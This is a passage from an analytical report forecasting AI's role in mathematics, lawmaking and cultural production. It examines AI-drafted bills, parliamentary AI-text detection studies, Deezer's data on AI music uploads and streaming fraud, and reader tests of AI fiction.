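The results in mathematics support forecasts of rapid automation in fields where a computer can settle most questions, such as theoretical computer science, parts of theoretical physics, and the design of algorithms and software. It is now reasonable to take as a central forecast that AI will produce most new results in these fields well before 2050, because AI already writes proofs that would establish a mathematician's career and the forecast requires only a few more years of progress.

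AI research itself is a harder case because it includes both easily measured work and open-ended work. AI agents have beaten human experts at measurable tasks like making a model train faster, but the agents in the shadow evaluations failed at choosing a good hypothesis and knowing when to abandon it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on each kind of work. If it depends mostly on measurable improvements, AI could automate most of it while remaining poor at open-ended research.

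Experimental biology and materials science should come later, and how soon depends on how much robots and simulations reduce the cost of checking results. In medicine the limit is time as well as money. If it takes about ten years to develop a drug and test it in people, there is time before 2050 for only two rounds in which the results of one drug shape the next. Better predictions could shorten some of this work, but researchers would still have to wait for the results of long trials.

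People also still choose most of the questions. The AI Scientist picks its own, but its best result so far is a workshop paper. The celebrated proofs answered questions that mathematicians had posed, sometimes more than a century ago, and already considered important. An AI that could answer every such question would produce most of what mathematicians now publish, but people would still decide which questions were worth asking. That could change, since choosing a question is partly a skill that AI could learn. But the choice also depends partly on what people want to know, which greater AI capability would not determine.

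Mathematicians also need time to accept a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof printed at the end of 2026 could not win before the end of 2028, even if AI found it in 88 hours. A person viewing one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years just to look at every line of the Riemann proof.

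Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Most applications require only knowing that a theorem is true. But mathematicians had hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them ideas to use elsewhere, and 17 million lines of unexplained code haven't yet done that. If research is partly meant to produce understanding, AI could produce nearly all new theorems by 2050 and still leave mathematicians with more work than they have now.

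## AI in lawmaking: drafts, detected text and official pilots

Legislators cannot use a computer to verify an AI-drafted bill the way mathematicians can verify an AI's proof, because a bill can be clear and consistent and still have effects its sponsors never intended. A forecast that AI will draft most law by 2050 therefore depends on how much work it takes to check the drafts and how much of the process parliaments and governments will hand over.

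### The steps of lawmaking

Officials gather evidence, lawyers draft a text and check it against existing law, and legislators amend it, debate it and vote. Other officials then put it into effect. Governments or legislators use AI, or plan to, at each of these steps except the vote.

| Step | Example of AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Britain: sorts consultation responses by theme | Experts check the themes |
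| Drafting | Kazakhstan: proposes text for a bill on children's safety online | Deputies and lawyers revise it |
| Checking | Italy: compares bills with drafting standards | Staff correct the text |
| Amending | Italy: groups similar amendments | Staff compare their substance |
| Debating | Britain and the Netherlands: writes or polishes speeches | Members deliver them |
| Voting | None in these countries | Elected members vote |
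| Implementing | United Arab Emirates: could process and issue trade licences | Applicants could object to a decision |

*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Italian tools and several others. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a program called Ulysses that classifies legislative material. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on the notes that explain a bill clause by clause, which is a cautious place to start because the notes aren't law.

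Albania has given AI a larger drafting job: helping to bring a huge body of EU law into its own so that it can join the European Union. The prime minister says this would otherwise take an army of translators and drafters, IE University reports. AI may come to draft this kind of law first, since the EU has already made most of the policy choices.

### How AI-text detectors work

Politicians rarely say when they have used AI, so much of the evidence comes from AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a passage. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one that is simple enough to follow step by step:

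1. They took 1,400 texts from each of two parliaments, written statements in Britain and motions in Sweden, all from before ChatGPT.
2. An AI model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new text from the summary alone, as a busy politician might ask it to.
3. A program compared the human paragraphs with the AI ones and gave a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. A word that appeared 30 times in AI text and 10 times in human text would start with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5.
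4. The program classified the paragraphs, adjusted the weights of the words in those it got wrong, and repeated the process.
5. To judge a new passage, the program adds up the weights: s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ. Here *fᵢ* is how often a word or pair appears, *wᵢ* is its weight, and *α* is a constant. A score of zero or more counts as AI.

One AI-written passage about foreign policy scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which is more common in human texts, cut the score to 8.8. Replacing several other words as well cut it to 2.9, still on the AI side. But when the researchers asked Google's Gemini to make the passage sound more human, its versions scored about −0.3. Light editing may therefore not get AI text past this detector, but asking a model to make the text sound more human sometimes will.

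The detector makes more errors on short passages. In tests, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs from Britain and 4.3% from Sweden. If such errors were independent, a British text with ten human-written paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.938¹⁰). Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs with scores far from zero.

Even with this stricter rule, the detector flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The rate was 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only from the end of November, and 15.5% by early 2026. If the false-alarm rate is still between 2.35% and 3.5%, about 12% or 13% of the 2026 statements contained AI text that the detector could recognise. Some of the rise could come from people picking up phrases from chatbots, but probably not most of it.

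Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, is a trained model, so outsiders can't read a list of weights to see how it classifies text. The Economist used it on parliamentary debates in September 2026 and reported the company's claim of one false positive in 24,000. University of Chicago researchers found an error rate near zero on longer texts. Pangram flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT, which is better evidence than the company's claim because it comes from parliamentary speeches, the kind of text The Economist was testing.

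Dutch politicians' own admissions provide a rare check on AI detection. Qazinform's *AI in parliament?* reports that Dutch journalists ran the AI detector Pangram on opening statements by all 150 members of the lower house. Even counting only speeches that Pangram rated as at least half AI-generated, they identified 68 members. All 68 acknowledged using AI, but said they had mainly used it to improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments. Pangram had apparently detected AI use correctly, but it couldn't show whether AI had supplied the arguments or tidied them up.

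### Why the counts differ

The published figures range from 2% to nearly half, largely because they count different things.

| Analysis | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, Britain | Words spoken in debates | 10% |
| Suvanto and colleagues, Britain, January to April 2026 | Written statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 15.5% |
| The same statements | Statements flagged as a whole | 2.1% |
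| Suvanto and colleagues, Sweden, 2025–26 session | Motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 9.4% |
| The same motions | Motions flagged as a whole | 6.5% |
| Norwegian analysis, reported by The Economist | Proposed laws containing AI text | One third |
| Dutch investigation, reported by Qazinform | Members with at least one flagged speech | 45% |

If a parliament publishes 100 texts, each with ten paragraphs of equal length, and 15 of the texts contain one AI-written paragraph, then 15% of the texts contain AI writing but AI wrote only 1.5% of the words. On those assumptions, The Economist's figure of one word in ten would mean much heavier use than the 15.5% figure for written statements.

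The two British analyses also cover different authors, since written statements usually come from ministers, while any MP can speak in a debate. The Economist found that speeches by ministers and party leaders rarely seemed to be AI-written, and that more than half of MPs barely used AI for speeches. The average of one word in ten therefore comes largely from a minority of heavy users, one of whom had three-quarters of his contributions flagged. Speeches by Australian and Canadian members were flagged at three times the British rate.

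Another widely reported figure is misleading. According to LBC's *Concern for accuracy as AI found to be 'used for 5% of Parliament speeches'*, 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches contained AI-assisted text. Those numbers match Suvanto and colleagues' sample of written statements from January 2021 to April 2026. The 5% (more exactly 5.8%) is therefore almost certainly an average over more than five years, including nearly two before ChatGPT, which makes it a poor measure of how much politicians use AI now.

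The 2.1% figure for whole British statements also needs caution, because it amounts to roughly six texts at the sample's average rate of about 790 statements a year. The Swedish figure is better evidence of a trend because it is based on far more documents and has risen in every session since 2021–22.

Most of these figures cover politicians' speeches, which don't change the law. In Britain, specialist government lawyers draft the government's bills. The Norwegian figure is the most relevant to forecasts about legislation, but it can include proposals with only a little AI text, and many proposals never pass.

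### Kazakhstan's first bill

In November 2026 Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, announced its first bill drafted with AI-Quryltai, a system that includes a model trained on more than 800,000 legal acts. The bill would require digital platforms to have parental controls and to label and verify apps and games. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* reports that the system analysed citizens' complaints, helped draft the text and flagged possible contradictions with other laws. This process resulted in more than 120 amendments.

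Calling the bill "AI-generated" credits the system with more than the evidence supports. The deputies behind the bill reviewed and refined every proposal from the system, with help from lawyers and security experts. The bill then went to the government for review while a parliamentary working group continued to revise it. Without a record of how much of the system's wording survived, nobody can say whether AI wrote most of the bill or produced a first draft that people largely replaced.

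AI-Quryltai's designers want it to cover every stage of a law, from identifying a public problem to studying court decisions after the law takes effect. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* describes it as still in development and pilot testing. The head of the parliament's AI laboratory says that AI doesn't set policy or make legal decisions, and that deputies remain responsible for their own decisions.

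Which AI-written bill counts as the first depends on the definition. A Brazilian municipality passed an AI-written law in 2023, and an American congressman introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT the same year. In Kazakhstan, by contrast, the parliament built the tool itself and used it on a substantial national bill.

### What the UAE's 70% means

The UAE's plan is the most ambitious, and news reports have muddled its best-known number. In April 2025 the cabinet approved what it called a regulatory intelligence ecosystem, which would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest changes. The official claim, in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, is that the system will "accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent". The figure covers the time and effort of research, drafting, evaluation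 and enactment.

Some accounts reported this gain in speed as a share of the work. *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (The Express Tribune, 2025) describes the system as automating 70% of lawmaking in its subheading, but as speeding up lawmaking by up to 70% in its text. These claims are very different because a government could automate 70% of the tasks and still save little time, if the remaining tasks take up most of the process (Amdahl's law). It could also shorten the process by 70% with little automation, by cutting consultation.

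The official wording is vague. If a law now takes ten months, 70% less time would mean three months, but working 70% faster would mean almost six. "Up to" also allows nearly any smaller improvement. A month after the announcement, the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) described shortening the legislative cycle from months to weeks and said human legislators would approve and issue the laws.

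The government's later statements kept that division. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a framework in which AI assists legislators and people decide at every critical point. In November 2026 the minister in charge, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the system was still under development and the government hoped to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026) in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The 70% figure was still a target for speed, and specialists would still review the drafts.

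The UAE may be able to adopt AI in lawmaking faster than most countries because its cabinet proposes federal laws and its Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so laws require less parliamentary bargaining. Its experience would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly AI could change lawmaking in Norway or the United States.

AI may gain authority over applying the law before it gains any over making it. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in April 2026 the UAE cabinet set a goal of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Al Hammadi gave the example of an agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. An agent that refuses a licence would hold a small amount of public power even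 if people had written the entire licensing law.

### Sorting 50,000 responses

Governments can delegate evidence-gathering more easily than drafting, because officials can repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. Britain's Consult tool handled more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The tool generates a list of topics for each question and then matches them to the responses, according to *Consult*, a description by the technology department, DSIT. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include freedom of choice and making healthy food cheaper.

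According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, or roughly half a penny per response. Experts then spent 22 hours on checks, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read every one closely. For a task of this size, human review has to mean checking the themes and a sample of responses.

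Greenberg reports for the news site Digit that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, which had two chances to find a match. If each response counts as either a match or a mismatch, Consult matched both groups in between 38% and 55% of cases, and agreed with a single group between 60% and 69% of the time on average. That is still higher than 55%, which supports the claim that the tool is about as consistent as people, but by a smaller margin than the published figures suggest.

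Consistency doesn't show that the responses represent the public. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School told Stokel-Walker that AI could flood consultations, and that a tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. If campaigners use AI to write thousands of letters and officials use AI to sort them, the most common theme may only reflect who sent the most letters. Schmitz suggests limiting each citizen to one submission.

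### Drafts that take longer to repair

The clearest evidence that AI-generated text can create more work comes from the US Congress, where the House Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into formal legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups now send the office text from Claude and ChatGPT. An adviser to the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would need to write them from scratch.

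The claim comes from one anonymous person, and the office has published no timings that would confirm it, but it is plausible. A lawyer can start drafting from a short note about what a member wants. If a staffer sends a polished but faulty AI-generated bill instead, the lawyer first has to work out which provisions the member meant and which the model added, and that can take longer than the time the staffer saved.

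The office was busy before AI became common. It prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three for every bill members introduced. Its lawyers have 22% less experience on average than they did three Congresses ago. Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel* reports that requests were 72% higher in 2025 than two years earlier, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

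The errors can look trivial, and fluent wording can make them hard to notice. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that models struggle to tell whether a sum of money is legally a tax credit, a deduction, an exemption or a grant. A model may also define "state" as the fifty states, which could exclude Washington, D.C., and Native American nations from a federal programme.

European Parliament officials have the same problem. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. In one case an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. Metsola, the Parliament's president, warned members in November 2026 that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating with colleagues.

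These failures may not last. Software can already look up whether a cited law exists, and a model with access to the current statute book should make fewer mistakes than a general chatbot. AI also catches errors that people miss. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in a gambling law, which was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax. The evidence from 2026 gives good reason to doubt that general chatbots save drafting offices time today, but it only weakly suggests that this will still be true in 2050.

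Executive agencies may go further than parliaments in using AI because they can issue binding regulations without a vote on each one. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini. Stokel-Walker, citing ProPublica, says it would draft supporting text for new rules, while McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, says it would draft the regulations themselves. Even supporting text carries legal risk, because American courts examine an agency's reasons. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency skips required procedures.

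### Knowledge, judgment and power

Legal scholars disagree about how large a role AI should have in lawmaking, even if its drafts become excellent. Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) presents the view of Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University. He thinks AI can greatly improve the work of supplying knowledge, such as collecting and comparing information, but that legislative judgment should stay with institutions that have democratic authority. This judgment includes choosing the law's direction, balancing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it.

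Part of McQue's argument is that laws shape the future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington similarly warns that models trained on existing laws may encourage conformity. This objection could weaken as models improve, and human drafters copy old laws too. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable AI is, because voters can't remove a model over a bad law the way they can remove a legislator.

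Zamboni's distinction is harder to apply in practice. A drafting detail, such as whether "state" includes Washington, D.C., can decide who receives money. A tool that sorts consultation responses also influences which concerns ministers notice. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that AI-assisted research had led her to a California law, on which she then based a bill. The tool had influenced which options she considered, although she made the choice herself.

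Sanders and Schneier, who predicted that AI-made legislation is coming, expect AI to speed up drafting and help legislators write more detailed and complex laws. Legislatures often leave details to government agencies because they lack the staff to settle them, so a legislature with good AI could keep more of that power for itself. In 2024, the US Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to be specific when it ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

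This could happen without any change in who votes. But legislators would gain power only if they or their staff understood the extra detail. Otherwise, influence would pass to whoever operated or supplied the drafting tool. In the UAE that is an office within the cabinet secretariat, so AI is more likely to strengthen the executive there. Priestley worries that lobbyists could get AI-drafted text into a bill without a lawyer's review, and that AI companies could shape the models that legislators use to write laws about AI.

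Public opinion doesn't yet support handing much authority to AI. Polling for The Economist found that British voters strongly disapprove of politicians using AI to write, and dislike it most in speeches. But IE University cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing parliamentarians with algorithms. That survey predates ChatGPT, and respondents may have been expressing irritation with politicians more than confidence in machines.

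Accountability requires at least disclosure, which is rare. Suvanto and colleagues found no text in their sample that disclosed AI use, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents. European Parliament staff must label such work, but elected members don't have to, and a binding rule for them may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

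These concerns apply mostly to giving AI the authority to decide. They would not much hinder a system in which AI drafts nearly every clause, lawyers check the text and elected members vote. AI could therefore draft most law by 2050 without any parliament giving up its power, whereas the RAND panel's automated plebiscites would have required parliaments to do so. Even the most ambitious governments say they don't want AI as a legislator.

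### What a scorable forecast would need

Of these official plans, the UAE's comes closest to a scorable forecast, because it has a date and a number. But its target is "up to 70 percent", which the government could claim to have met by producing one minor regulation 70% faster. A better version would compare the median number of days from proposal to publication for the same types of law before and after the system opens.

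A forecast about AI-drafted law would have to specify:

- the legislature, and whether regulations and amendments count as well as statutes
- whether the share refers to laws or to words, and to first drafts or final text
- how much human editing a passage can receive and still count as AI-drafted
- who will supply the evidence
- a date and a probability

For example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance that AI will write the first draft of more than half the words in the acts that Britain's Parliament passes in 2040, according to the drafting lawyers' records. Keeping those records would be difficult, and detectors may not be able to replace them. Detectors work now because current models' writing has recognisable patterns, but Suvanto and colleagues could train theirs only on existing models. By 2040 lawyers will have edited the drafts, later models will write differently, and people may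 have picked up more of the models' phrases. Drafting offices would need to start logging AI's contributions while they can still tell which words it wrote.

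## AI in music, writing and film: output, audiences and income

Just as the share of law that AI drafts depends on whether one counts bills or words, the share of culture that it produces depends on what one counts. Forecasts often confuse four measures:

- the share of new works that AI makes
- the share of people's listening, reading or viewing that goes to those works
- the share of income that the works earn
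- the works' standing with audiences, meaning how much people value a work once they know that AI made it

Music has the best data on all four, and they give very different pictures of how far AI has come.

### Is half of new music made by AI?

The French streaming service Deezer has scanned new uploads for AI-generated music since January 2025. It counts tracks that a model generated entirely from a prompt and excludes songs that people made with some AI help.

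Music models leave faint traces in the sound that software can detect but people usually can't hear. The traces differ between models, so Deezer's tool can also identify which model made a track. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. With about 95,000 human tracks a day, that is fewer than ten false alarms a day, too few to affect the totals. But these are Deezer's own figures for a product it sells, and the tool would probably miss more tracks from a new model that it had not yet learned to recognise.

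AI tracks made up about 10% of uploads to Deezer in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's later figures show that this share rose quickly, while AI tracks' share of streams (plays by users) stayed low.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
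| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The Next Web reported that AI songs made up more than half of all uploads in June, but the notes at the end of Deezer's press release apply the 50% figure only to "peak days". The error comes partly from the release's headline, which says much the same as The Next Web. The 90,000 figure is a daily average for the month.

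Deezer did not give an average AI share for June, but earlier figures allow an estimate. About 95,000 of the 170,000 daily uploads that Leong reported for April in *AI-Generated Music Surges to 44% of New Uploads on Deezer* were human-made, and the November and January figures imply about 97,000 and 94,000. If there were also 95,000 human-made uploads a day in June, AI's average share was 90,000 ÷ 185,000, or 49%. "About half" therefore fairly describes the month, but "more than half" is true only of the busiest days. The steady number of human-made uploads also suggests that AI songs have not so far replaced them.

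*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference comes to almost 118,000 tracks a day in 2026, well above the reported uploads. Deezer may also have scanned older parts of its catalogue, which could explain the gap. The 13.4 million tracks equal about 11% of Deezer's 120 million songs, not roughly 1% as stated in Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026).

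### What people listen to

Most plays of AI music on Deezer come from bots. Fraudsters upload large numbers of tracks and use bots to play them so they can collect royalties. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) estimated that up to 70% of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. By January, Deezer (2026) had raised its estimate for 2025 to as much as 85%, depending on the month.

A rough estimate of genuine listening is therefore

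share of all streams × (1 − fraudulent share)

- November 2025: 0.5% × (1 − 0.70) = 0.15%
- 2026, low end: 1% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.15%
- 2026, high end: 3% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.45%

These are minimum figures, because the fraud rates are the highest that Deezer found. AI's share of uploads rose from a third to about half in seven months, while its share of genuine listening either stayed the same or tripled to less than half a percent. If that share kept tripling every seven months, AI would account for half of all listening in about two and a half years, but if it stayed the same, AI would never reach half. The data are consistent with both possibilities, so they are a poor basis for a forecast of 2050.

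The 2026 figures favour the slower reading. Deezer's estimate of AI's share of streams stayed at 1–3% from January to June, although daily AI uploads rose by half. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) put the share at about 0.5% in September 2025. It was still about 0.5% in November, although AI had by then reached 34% of uploads.

AI has made streaming fraud easier, but most of the fraud doesn't come from AI tracks. Deezer classed 8% of its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. Even if AI tracks made up 3% of streams all year and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for about a third of the fraud.

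Deezer attributes the low listening figures to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. The policy must have some effect, but Apple Music's figures suggest it isn't the main explanation. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of Apple's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. Apple has no publicly known equivalent of Deezer's exclusion, according to the French technology site Clubic.

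El Colombiano's *La música con IA no domina* reports that an Apple memo also said 65% of songs made on AI platforms had never been played. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparable one for new songs by people, many of which also go unheard. But it fits the view that the extra songs mostly compete with one another for very little attention.

Some AI songs do find an audience. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, which DW describes as an entirely AI-made act, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with a small number of sales. This makes it much easier to achieve than the top-40 hit in AI Impacts' surveys. An AI cover of "Papaoutai" went viral in January 2026, according to Channels TV's *Global Music Market Grows, Calls For AI Compensation* (2026). The Belgian musician Stromae had written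 the song and already made it famous.

AI music has also reached many more people than its share of listening might suggest. Deezer examined the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* notes that the 57% covers only these new subscribers, who may differ from other listeners.

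The 57% figure is also compatible with very little AI music in each library. If everyone had saved 500 songs and one in every 600 saved songs was AI-generated, about 57% of libraries would contain at least one AI-generated song (1 − (599/600)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57). One in 600 is about 0.17%, close to the low estimate of genuine listening.

### Income

Streaming services mostly divide royalties by each track's share of plays, so AI music's share of income should be close to its share of genuine listening, provided the services catch fraudulent streams. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, and Paste Magazine reports that Tidal pays nothing for AI songs.

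The recorded-music industry's revenue rose 6.4% to $31.7 billion in 2025, Channels TV reports, with nearly 70% of it from streaming. If AI tracks had earned 0.5% of the streaming revenue, they would have made about $110 million.

A small share could still hurt some musicians. Jess Partridge, who heads the European Music Managers Alliance, told the news agency Anadolu that if emerging artists receive only 6% of streams, then 3% going to AI is "a huge number". Her comparison uses the top of Deezer's range, which includes fraudulent streams, so it overstates the loss on Deezer. But her general point is right, because AI songs are more likely to replace an unknown act in a background playlist than a star like Taylor Swift.

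### Telling AI from human work

Deezer's best-known finding is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. In October 2025, the research company Ipsos played three clips to each of 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which, if any, were fully AI-generated. The clips were two AI-generated rock tracks and one rock track from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

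According to *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, anyone who got only two of the three clips right counted as a failure, so the 97% doesn't mean that people misjudged 97% of the clips.

The 3% who passed are also fewer than chance would predict, since someone who tossed a coin for each clip would get all three right 12.5% of the time. A likely explanation is that most people assume music is human unless something sounds wrong. If listeners could hear no difference and called each clip AI one time in five, about 3% would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The result is good evidence that these AI clips sounded human, but three clips from one genre can't show how often AI music in general would fool people.

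Fiction has been tested more carefully. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked people with graduate training in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. AI models did the same task, and 159 expert and ordinary readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

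The result depended on how the researchers prepared the model. When they gave ordinary chatbots instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and above 1 means a preference for AI). When they instead trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Non-expert readers had mixed views of the ordinary chatbots' writing, but they also shifted towards AI when the model was trained further.

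This is strong evidence that AI can write a short literary passage that skilled readers like, but weaker evidence about novels, which have to stay coherent for hundreds of pages. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style, which may not be what they do best. And the better model depended on books that people had already written, so the test doesn't show that AI could have developed those styles itself.

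Blind tests also leave out the fourth measure, standing. People often learn who made a work, and some of them care. According to The Straits Times, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said that users replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". If he's right, AI could do well in background music without producing many artists whom people would buy a concert ticket to see.

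### Articles and film

The marketing firm Graphite made a similar count for written text in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), running an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. AI-generated articles overtook human ones in November 2024, but their share then levelled off at about half. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, too few to explain the rise.

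Graphite also found that only about 14% of the articles appearing in Google's search results were AI-generated. Web publishing therefore has the same gap as music, though a less extreme one, between what AI produces and what people are likely to see. The levelling-off is also a reason not to extend Deezer's upload figures in a straight line. AI articles are almost free to make, but publishers gain little from making more if search engines don't show them.

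Film has no comparable count, so the evidence comes from individual productions. One of the best documented is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series on Netflix. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that its makers had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, and had finished the shot ten times faster than with conventional effects. He called it the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix original. The rest of the series had a human cast and crew, so AI was assisting people.

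A Chinese production used AI much more extensively. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) describes *Qianqiu Shisong*, an animated series based on classical poems. The state broadcaster China Media Group launched the series in February 2024, and the studio said it had used AI at every step, from design to video generation and post-production. People may still have checked the AI's work, and a state broadcaster can air a programme even if few people want to watch it.

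### Attitudes and rules

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a second survey of 9,000 people in the same eight countries, published in November 2026. About 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. The share who opposed putting fully AI-generated tracks in the main charts rose from 52% to 60%. Respondents were more relaxed about AI as a tool, and 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use it to produce, mix or master a track.

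37% of Americans considered AI a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year, and 51% expected it to play a significant part in making music, down 11 points. In Brazil, 61% considered it a valuable tool.

Deezer gains from demand for labels and filters, so it has a stake in these results. But the data company Luminate also found falling interest in AI music, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The decline was mostly among people who had gone from a positive view to a negative one between May and November 2025. About a third of respondents didn't care either way.

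It's unclear how much these attitudes affect what people do. Music Week (2026) reports that 43% of streaming users say they would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening to it. They can only do that if they know the track is AI-generated, and the 57% figure suggests that many don't. Apple's labelling of AI tracks will provide a useful test, because listening to those tracks should fall if people object to AI music as much as they tell pollsters.

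The platforms' rules have become stricter:

| Service | Rule for AI music |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels it and keeps it out of recommendations; deletes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months; plans a filter for December 2026 |
| Qobuz | Labels it and keeps it out of recommendations |
| Spotify | Keeps profiles marked "AI Persona" out of recommendations by default |
| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to disclose AI; plans a visible label for late 2026 |
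| Tidal | Pays no royalties for it |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI |

These rules mostly target songs that AI makes alone, and the same industry is making deals over AI that uses existing artists' work. Anadolu reports that Spotify and Universal Music Group have announced a tool for fans to make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. Channels TV reports that Warner Music has reached an agreement with the AI music company Suno to pay artists whose work goes into AI tracks. AI could therefore become part of most new music even if the platforms keep discouraging music without a human artist.

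American copyright law has a similar effect, because it protects only works with a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as its sole author. Two months earlier, the office had concluded that, with current technology, writing a prompt doesn't give a person enough control to count as the author. People can still claim copyright in the parts they write, arrange or substantially change.

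American copyright law doesn't protect fully AI-generated works, so their owners can't use it to stop others from copying them. This gives film studios and record labels a strong reason to keep people involved in their most valuable works. It matters much less for background music in a shop, which nobody is likely to copy. AI music can still earn money, because a streaming service can pay royalties on a song without copyright. Congress could change the rule well before 2050, so it is better evidence about the next few years than about mid-century.

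### A forecast that comes due in 2028

In 2024, the consulting firm PMP Strategy forecast how much of the music market AI would take by 2028. It did this for CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. It multiplied the expected size of each part of the market by the share it thought fully AI-generated music would win. It projected that AI would take about 20% of revenue on traditional streaming platforms and about 60% from music libraries, which sell ready-made music for adverts, videos and public places.

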